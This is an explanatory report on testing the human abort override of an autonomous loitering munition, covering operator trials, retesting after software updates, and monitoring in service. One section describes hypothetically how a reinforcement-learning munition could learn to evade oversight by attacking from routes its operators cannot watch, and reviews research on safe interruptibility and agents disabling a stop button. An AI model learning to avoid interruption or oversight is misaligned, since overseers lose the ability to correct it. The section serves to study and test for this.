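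The operators should be typical of the soldiers who will use the munition. Engineers and test pilots know the munition's weaknesses too well, so their results would overstate how well typical soldiers can use the override, while poorly prepared soldiers would understate it. Before the 2006 Patriot test, Hawley's team found that the soldiers were completing their training events without reaching the required level of performance. Testers should therefore measure each operator's skill before the trial, and the training should be no longer or better than the army intends to give everyone who will use the munition.

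The test also has to give operators a realistic workload, particularly if one operator supervises several munitions. Suppose an operator looks at each screen in turn for two seconds, notices an error only on reaching the screen that shows it, and then responds with the same spread of times as before. With five seconds available, the share of late commands rises quickly as the number of munitions increases.

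| Munitions diving at once | Commands that come too late |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 49% |

The model is simple, and a real operator would look more often at the munition closest to impact. Still, a buyer who plans to give each operator four munitions cannot rely on a trial with one. Staggering the dives so that no two overlap would remove most of the problem.

Testers also need to measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They could show the same dive at a bus to two groups of 50 operators, one that sees the video with the recogniser's wrong label, "lorry", and one that sees only the video. If 44 operators abort in time without the label and 34 with it, the wrong label has lowered the rate of timely aborts by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Testers should make the same comparison with correct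 labels, because a label that speeds up most decisions may be worth keeping. The builder could then try to reduce the harm it does, for instance by showing it only when the operator asks.

### Needless aborts

An operator who aborts every attack never misses an error, so trials have to include plenty of attacks that should go ahead, and testers have to count how many of these the operators abort.

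Even a low rate of needless aborts can stop more sound attacks than faulty ones, because sound attacks are much more common. Suppose ten attacks in 1,000 contain an error. If operators stop 92% of those and needlessly abort 5% of the rest, they stop about nine faulty attacks and about 50 sound ones. Most needless aborts are less serious than a wrong strike, since the munition can often attack again. But it may lack the battery for a second attempt, the target may escape, and troops relying on the strike may be harmed.

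Testers can use both rates to tell whether operators have become better at recognising errors or merely more cautious. Psychologists calculate a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of bad attacks aborted) − z(share of good attacks aborted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Operators who stop 92% of bad attacks and 5% of good ones have a d′ of about 3, as do operators who stop 99% of bad attacks and 25% of good ones. The second group looks much safer if testers count only the bad attacks that operators fail to stop, but it is no better at telling a bus from a lorry.

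The right balance between stopping mistaken attacks and letting sound ones proceed depends on the mission, so the buyer has to choose it. The buyer might require operators to stop at least 85% of attacks in which an error becomes visible six seconds before impact, and to call off no more than 5% of sound attacks. Without the second limit, the builder could pass the test by training operators to abort whenever they feel any doubt.

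### Whether people can supervise a weapon at machine speed

Some critics think that humans supervise fast weapons in name only. Hawley came close to this view after working on air defence for more than 35 years. People are bad at watching for long uneventful periods and then intervening within seconds, and Hawley calls demanding that they do so reliably "an unreasonable performance expectation". In Hawley's experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the official policy on human control.

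Asking for a person's approval before each attack is not necessarily better. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the UN talks, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little or no judgment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

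Others believe better design and training can keep supervision real. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley does not want to give up on automated weapons either, and points out that people who intervene too much could be overwhelmed by a mass missile attack. But users have to accept that the system makes mistakes, and crews need long practice with difficult cases. After 2003 the Army began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, although Hawley found that it had not substantially lengthened their training.

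*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for keeping people in lethal decisions in close ground combat. As a platoon leader in Afghanistan, Ramos authorised fire on the wrong position after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to it, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged contradictions in the reports but should not have made the decision. This is a reasonable case for combining AI with human judgment, although it also shows that people with good information make the Patriot crews' mistake. Ramos is more willing to accept autonomous weapons in open skies, where there is less clutter, but that distinction may be less reliable than it seems because the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns all happened in the air.

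Much of the disagreement is about how much time the operator has. Suppose better training and displays cut the median response time from 2.5 seconds to 1.5 without changing the relative spread.

| Error visible before impact | Time to respond | Late commands, median 2.5 seconds | Late commands, median 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1 second | 97% | 79% |
| 4 seconds | 3 seconds | 36% | 8% |
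| 6 seconds | 5 seconds | 8% | 1% |

The critics are right about the top row, where no plausible training would let operators stop most attacks. A buyer who counts the operator as a safeguard there is mistaken. In the other two rows, training and design make a large difference, so it would be wrong to dismiss supervision altogether. The figures are invented, but operator trials can produce real ones for any weapon.

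Limits on use can move attacks out of the top row. A commander could forbid dives where people might step out from behind a building at the last moment, or allow only one dive at a time. The builder could make the munition show its chosen target on the screen for ten seconds, then dive only if the operator confirms. A slow or distracted operator would then lose a target instead of allowing a wrong strike. Operators might start to confirm by reflex, so testers would have to plant errors in these trials too.

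Such limits can keep crews from firing in time. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, and therefore shot down no more allied aircraft. But the rule worked partly because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, and Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission.

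## Retesting after updates, retraining and learning in use

The failure rates from the munition and operator trials apply to the version that testers flew, but troops may receive a different one. Before delivery, a builder might compress the image recogniser to fit a cheaper processor, for example, and the Department of Defense tells operational testers to consider how such a conversion affects a model. After delivery, software updates, retraining and learning during use can change the weapon further.

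A software update changes code written by programmers or AI coding tools. Engineers can list the changed lines and trace which other parts of the program use them, but they may miss indirect effects, such as a new map display that takes processor time from the abort command.

Retraining gives a learned component new examples, such as pictures of a vehicle the enemy has just introduced. It can change millions of numbers inside the component, and nobody can tell from those numbers which scenes the new version will handle differently.

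Learning during use changes the weapon after its last test. For example, a tracker might adjust during the dive to how the target looks in the current light. Each munition then becomes a separate version, and testers can only sample the ways it might develop. They could let 30 munitions learn under different conditions and command ten aborts from each, but those 300 aborts might provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials.

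Changes outside the munition matter too. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. An update to the control station could delay an abort even if nobody has touched the munition, so testers should record the version of everything in the abort path.

### What 300 trials of three versions are worth

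Suppose the builder updates the munition twice during testing. Testers fly 100 trials of each of the three versions, and all 300 aborts work. For 300 clean trials the upper confidence bound is 1.0%, but here it applies to the average failure rate of the three versions, and troops will get only the last one. Its own 100 trials give a bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

If the first two versions never fail and the third fails 3% of the time, the munition still has about a 5% chance of getting through all the trials without a failure. With 500 timely abort commands a year, a 3% failure rate would mean 15 failures instead of the five the buyer accepted. To claim the 1% bound for the third version, the builder has to show that the 200 earlier trials are relevant to it.

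### When earlier trials still count

The builder's best argument is that the update did not change a separate abort path. Engineers can confirm that the abort unit's program is unchanged by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole program, before and after the update. Testers should still repeat the low-battery aborts, since a larger recogniser might draw more power.

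An unchanged abort path can still fail if the update changes what the munition is doing when the command arrives. In the earlier 45-degree dive, a command sent one second before impact left about 0.56 seconds for all the delays, and the separate path needed 0.26. If new targeting software steepens the dive to 75 degrees at the same speed, the munition is about 50 metres up one second before impact and loses 40 metres in pulling out. It covers the remaining 10 metres in about 0.2 seconds, which is less than the 0.26 the path needs, so the abort comes too late.

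An update can also make the operator trials out of date. If the new version strays further from its expected path in normal flight, operators will take longer to notice a fault than they did in trials of the old version.

Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. Computers can run most of them overnight, and the Department of Defense wants testers to automate them as far as possible. The set should include a test for every failure that engineers have repaired. These tests are good at catching old faults that return, but they can easily miss a new fault in a situation that nobody thought to include.

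Testers can learn more by running the old and new versions on the same cases and comparing the results, a method called differential testing. Suppose they replay 10,000 recorded dives, drawn from the operational profile, on the munition's own computer, and the abort outcome never differs. At 97.5% confidence, the two versions differ in at most 0.04% of cases. If the old version passed 300 clean trials, its failure rate is at most 1.2% at the same confidence. Adding the two gives a bound of about 1.3% for the new version at 95% confidence, without new flights. The calculation depends on the replay being realistic. In a recorded dive, the video stays the same whatever the munition does, but in flight, a small difference in steering changes what the camera records next.

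Comparing case by case also shows new failures that an average would hide. Suppose the old version aborts too late in 60 of 10,000 simulated dives and a retrained version in 50. Retraining may have fixed 35 of the old failures and added 25 new ones, all in dives over wet roofs. Commanders who had learned where the old version failed would not know to avoid wet roofs.

If none of these arguments is conclusive, testers can give the earlier trials partial weight in a Bayesian calculation. The table combines the flat prior from the earlier calculations with the 200 clean trials of the two older versions.

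| Weight of each earlier trial | Total evidence, in trials | Upper bound for the fielded version | Further clean trials needed to show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.9% | 198 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 2.0% | 148 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1.5% | 98 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 0 |

The Pentagon's operational test office has paid for research on this kind of pooling. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) describes Bayesian approaches that combine contractor, developmental and operational tests with simulation results, as part of a programme that includes weapons "built to change over time". Some methods estimate the weight from how well the old and new results agree. These methods are little help here, because two clean records agree perfectly even if one version has a rare fault that the other lacks. Engineers have to justify the weight based on what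 the update changed, and they should do so before they see the new results.

### The directive's rules on retesting

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any further changes after the initial operational test, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". This rule applies to every acquisition route. The directive's glossary does not define "critical safety feature", so the buyer should name the abort function as one in the contract.

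The buyer should also define "degraded", preferably by response time, since a few hundred trials cannot reliably show that the failure rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. For example, the buyer could count the abort as degraded if an update adds more than 25 milliseconds to its response time.

Testers should compare each update with the last fully tested version. Over open country, the integrated design takes 350 of the 560 milliseconds available for an abort. If each update adds 20 milliseconds, none exceeds the limit when testers compare it only with the previous release, but after 11 updates the abort takes 570 milliseconds and comes too late.

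The department also requires testing to identify new operating states. An operating state is one or more variables that reflect the system's status, and a state transition matrix describes which states can follow which. Each new or revised state gets its own tests at the direction of the operational test office, and changes to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system.

A simple version of the munition has three states: searching, diving and aborted. It can leave the aborted state only on a new order. Suppose an update adds a holding state, in which the munition circles and remembers its target while the operator decides. Testers would have to check that an abort works from the holding state, and also check the new transitions between states. If an aborted munition can enter the holding state by itself and then dive on the remembered target, the update has created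 a way to attack again without a new order. Testing only the holding state could miss this, which is a good reason to retest the whole system when the transitions change.

The rules on states are less useful for retraining. A retrained recogniser may keep the same states and transitions but still slow an abort over a crowded street. Testers have to catch that fault under the general rule on safety features.

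The senior officials who approved an autonomous weapon must review a modified version if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval. A change of policy can matter as much as a change of software. Tan notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. If an army stopped requiring operators to confirm each target, the earlier operator trials would no longer apply, even if the weapon's software stayed the same. Operators would have to notice and stop bad attacks instead of approving good ones.

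The department wants changes to be fast as well as safe. Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests have shown the weapon can be reprogrammed "with sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible because a fault that spreads to every munition needs a quick repair. But if engineers retrain the recogniser in a day and testers then need six weeks to show that aborts still work, troops must either wait six weeks or use a version with little evidence that its aborts work. A test of rapid reprogramming should therefore measure the time from finding a fault to fielding a retested repair. The builder should also prevent routine updates from changing the abort unit's program, so that a hasty repair to the recogniser cannot damage it.

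### When updates arrive faster than trials

A 299-trial test is manageable for one release a year. With monthly releases and ten trials a day, testers would need about 360 days of flying a year, more than the 250 they might have.

The department's software acquisition pathway, a route for buying software that developers improve continuously, requires new releases at least once a year, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*. Programmes on the pathway must still meet safety-critical software standards. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, ask whether the pathway is sufficient for AI, which differs from ordinary software because it depends on changing data and evolving models.

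The latest policy is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September that covers nearly all of the department's software beyond the research and prototype stages. It directs the operational test office to have testers work alongside the automated systems that build and release software. The testers are to accept validated automated test results and data from systems in use as evidence, if they are realistic enough. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

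This could work well for the logic of an abort unit, which a computer can test millions of times overnight. But an automated test on a server provides no evidence about a voltage drop during a hard pull-up. Someone also has to decide which results are realistic enough. The GAO had already recommended that the department require iterative testing, including with digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. The department fully agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

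Public examples of weapons programmes that have solved the problem are hard to find. The AIM-9X missile programme, for example, lacked the resources for enough live firings of a later software version. The X-62A team relied on a separate, unchanged monitor when it changed its learned software between flights, but this was an experiment with a pilot on board.

The munition's builder could combine these approaches. Each monthly update would go through the automated regression tests, the comparison with the old version, and 30 abort flights. Thirty flights have a 96% chance of revealing a fault that breaks one abort in ten, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that breaks one in 100. Once a year, or whenever an update changes the abort path or how the munition dives, testers would repeat the full 299 trials. This plan takes about 660 trials a year instead of nearly 3,600. However, troops could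 use a version with a rare new fault for months, so the plan is much easier to defend for the separate path than for the integrated design.

### How overrides change what a weapon learns

Overrides can change a weapon's later behaviour if it learns from experience. The builder might retrain the recogniser on recordings of real attacks and label each aborted attack as a mistake. But operators abort some attacks because the recogniser has picked a bus, and others because a child has walked up to a genuine enemy lorry. Labelling the second group as mistakes would train the recogniser not to treat lorries as targets. The builder needs to record why the operator aborted, because the button press alone does not show the reason.

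The effect can be more dangerous with reinforcement learning. Suppose a version of the munition uses it to learn which approach route scores higher on average. A completed attack from the north, where the operator has a clear view, scores 10. One from the south, where buildings block the view, scores 8 because it takes longer. An aborted attack scores 0. Operators abort half of the northern attacks but none of the southern ones, because they cannot see what is wrong there. The northern route then averages 5 points and the southern route 8, so the munition learns to avoid its operators' oversight by attacking from the south, although nobody programmed it to do so.

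In their 2016 paper "Safely Interruptible Agents", Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong warned that a learner may come to avoid interruptions, "for example by disabling the red button" (quoted in *new paper safely interruptible agents*, a 2016 announcement by MIRI, an AI safety research institute). They wanted learners that neither avoid nor seek interruptions, and found that whether a learner meets this goal depends on how it updates its estimates.

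Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of each action from the reward it brings and the value of what comes next:

Q-learning: new estimate = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: new estimate = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a discount for later rewards, which can be set to 1 in this example, and each method moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one. When an operator aborts a northern attack, the next action taken is to pull up, which is worth 0. Sarsa counts this and arrives at 5 for the northern route. Q-learning uses the best available action, which is to continue the dive, so it arrives at 10 and still prefers the north. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that Sarsa becomes so with a simple change, which is to use the action the software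 would have chosen without the interruption.

The proof has conditions that a weapon may not meet. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the learner must keep exploring, and that the chance of an interruption taking effect must stay below 100%, approaching it only in the limit, because software that was always stopped at the same point would never learn what lies beyond it. Suppose the nth interruption in a given situation fails to take effect with probability 1/√n. After 10,000 interruptions, one in 100 still fails. That rate is acceptable in a simulator, but in a real attack it would account for the entire failure rate that the buyer allows.

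The guarantee also applies to what the software learns after unlimited experience, and a real weapon has to stop learning long before that. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the software keeps a separate estimate for every situation, but a munition that learns from video would need a neural network to generalise between scenes.

A reviewer also cannot tell from the name of a learning method how it will respond to interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes simple test environments, attributes differences in this response to whether a method learns about the best behaviour or about its own actual behaviour. But *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that this division does not predict the response, since one version of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning. Even Q-learning goes wrong if the builder records the data badly. If the builder logs "continue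 the dive" as the action and 0 as the score whenever an operator aborts, Q-learning will also value the northern route at 5.

To check for this effect, testers can train two copies of the software in the same simulator, one with interruptions and one without, and compare their routes, heights and timing. A preference for places with a poor view or a weak radio link would be a clear warning. Testers still have to test the abort itself, because a munition's radio may not work even if its software is indifferent to interruptions. Software that ignores aborts when it learns also cannot use them to correct repeated mistakes, such as choosing buses as targets.

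### Monitoring in service

Before fielding, the department's senior officials must verify that a monitoring system is in place to detect changes outside the weapon itself, in its environment, input data and use. Operational testers are supposed to help promptly detect data drift, a change in the inputs a model receives.

Drift detection can give a warning before any abort fails, because every flight provides data. Suppose 2% of the dives in testing had more than 300 objects in view, but 12 of the first 100 dives in a new campaign do. If the rate were still 2%, a count that high would occur by chance about once in a million times. The army could then restrict the integrated design to less crowded areas while testers fly more trials over busy scenes. A monitor that counts objects would not detect a new enemy jammer, so the army has to track several measures, including radio quality and abort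 delay.

The army should also record every abort command, along with when the operator pressed the control, when the munition responded, the software version, the conditions and the outcome. Failed aborts are the hardest to record because the munition usually destroys itself and its log, and if the radio link caused the failure, the munition could not have transmitted the log either, so the control station needs its own record. If analysts leave out attacks with missing data, they will probably leave out the failures. The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses would help only if units report them.

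Even with good records, evidence builds up slowly because aborts are rare. In this table, we assume 500 timely abort commands a year across the whole army, none of which fails.

| Time between releases | Aborts per version | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 500 | 0.6% |
| Three months | 125 | 2.4% |
| One month | 42 | 6.9% |

An army that aborts 50 attacks a year would need six years with one version to match a 299-trial test.

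A rise in the failure rate also takes time to detect. Suppose the army withdraws a version if four or more aborts fail in 100. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 2% of batches will reach that threshold by chance. If the rate has jumped to 5%, the army has a 74% chance of noticing after 100 aborts, which take about ten weeks. By then, about five attacks that operators tried to stop will have gone ahead.

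The army therefore needs triggers for retesting that apply before statistics are available. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria for further testing after fielding. For the munition, the triggers might look like this.

| What the army observes | Response |
|---|---|
| Inputs outside the tested range | Restrict use to tested conditions and plan more trials |
| Abort delay 25 milliseconds longer than in testing | Find the cause and repeat the late-command trials |
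| One failed abort | Replay the attack and suspend use in similar conditions until engineers know the cause |
| Four failed aborts in 100, or a fault that could affect every munition | Withdraw the version |

Withdrawing a version is easier if troops can return to the previous one, and the department wants testers to support this ability. But the earlier version may not recognise the enemy's new vehicles or work with the current control station. Testers should try switching back before anyone needs to, and should test an abort once the old software is reinstalled.

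Units can add to the evidence by commanding aborts during training flights with inert munitions. Twenty aborts a month would add 240 trials a year, and each would leave an intact munition and a complete log. These flights would mostly take place in good weather without jamming, so analysts should keep the results separate from the combat record.
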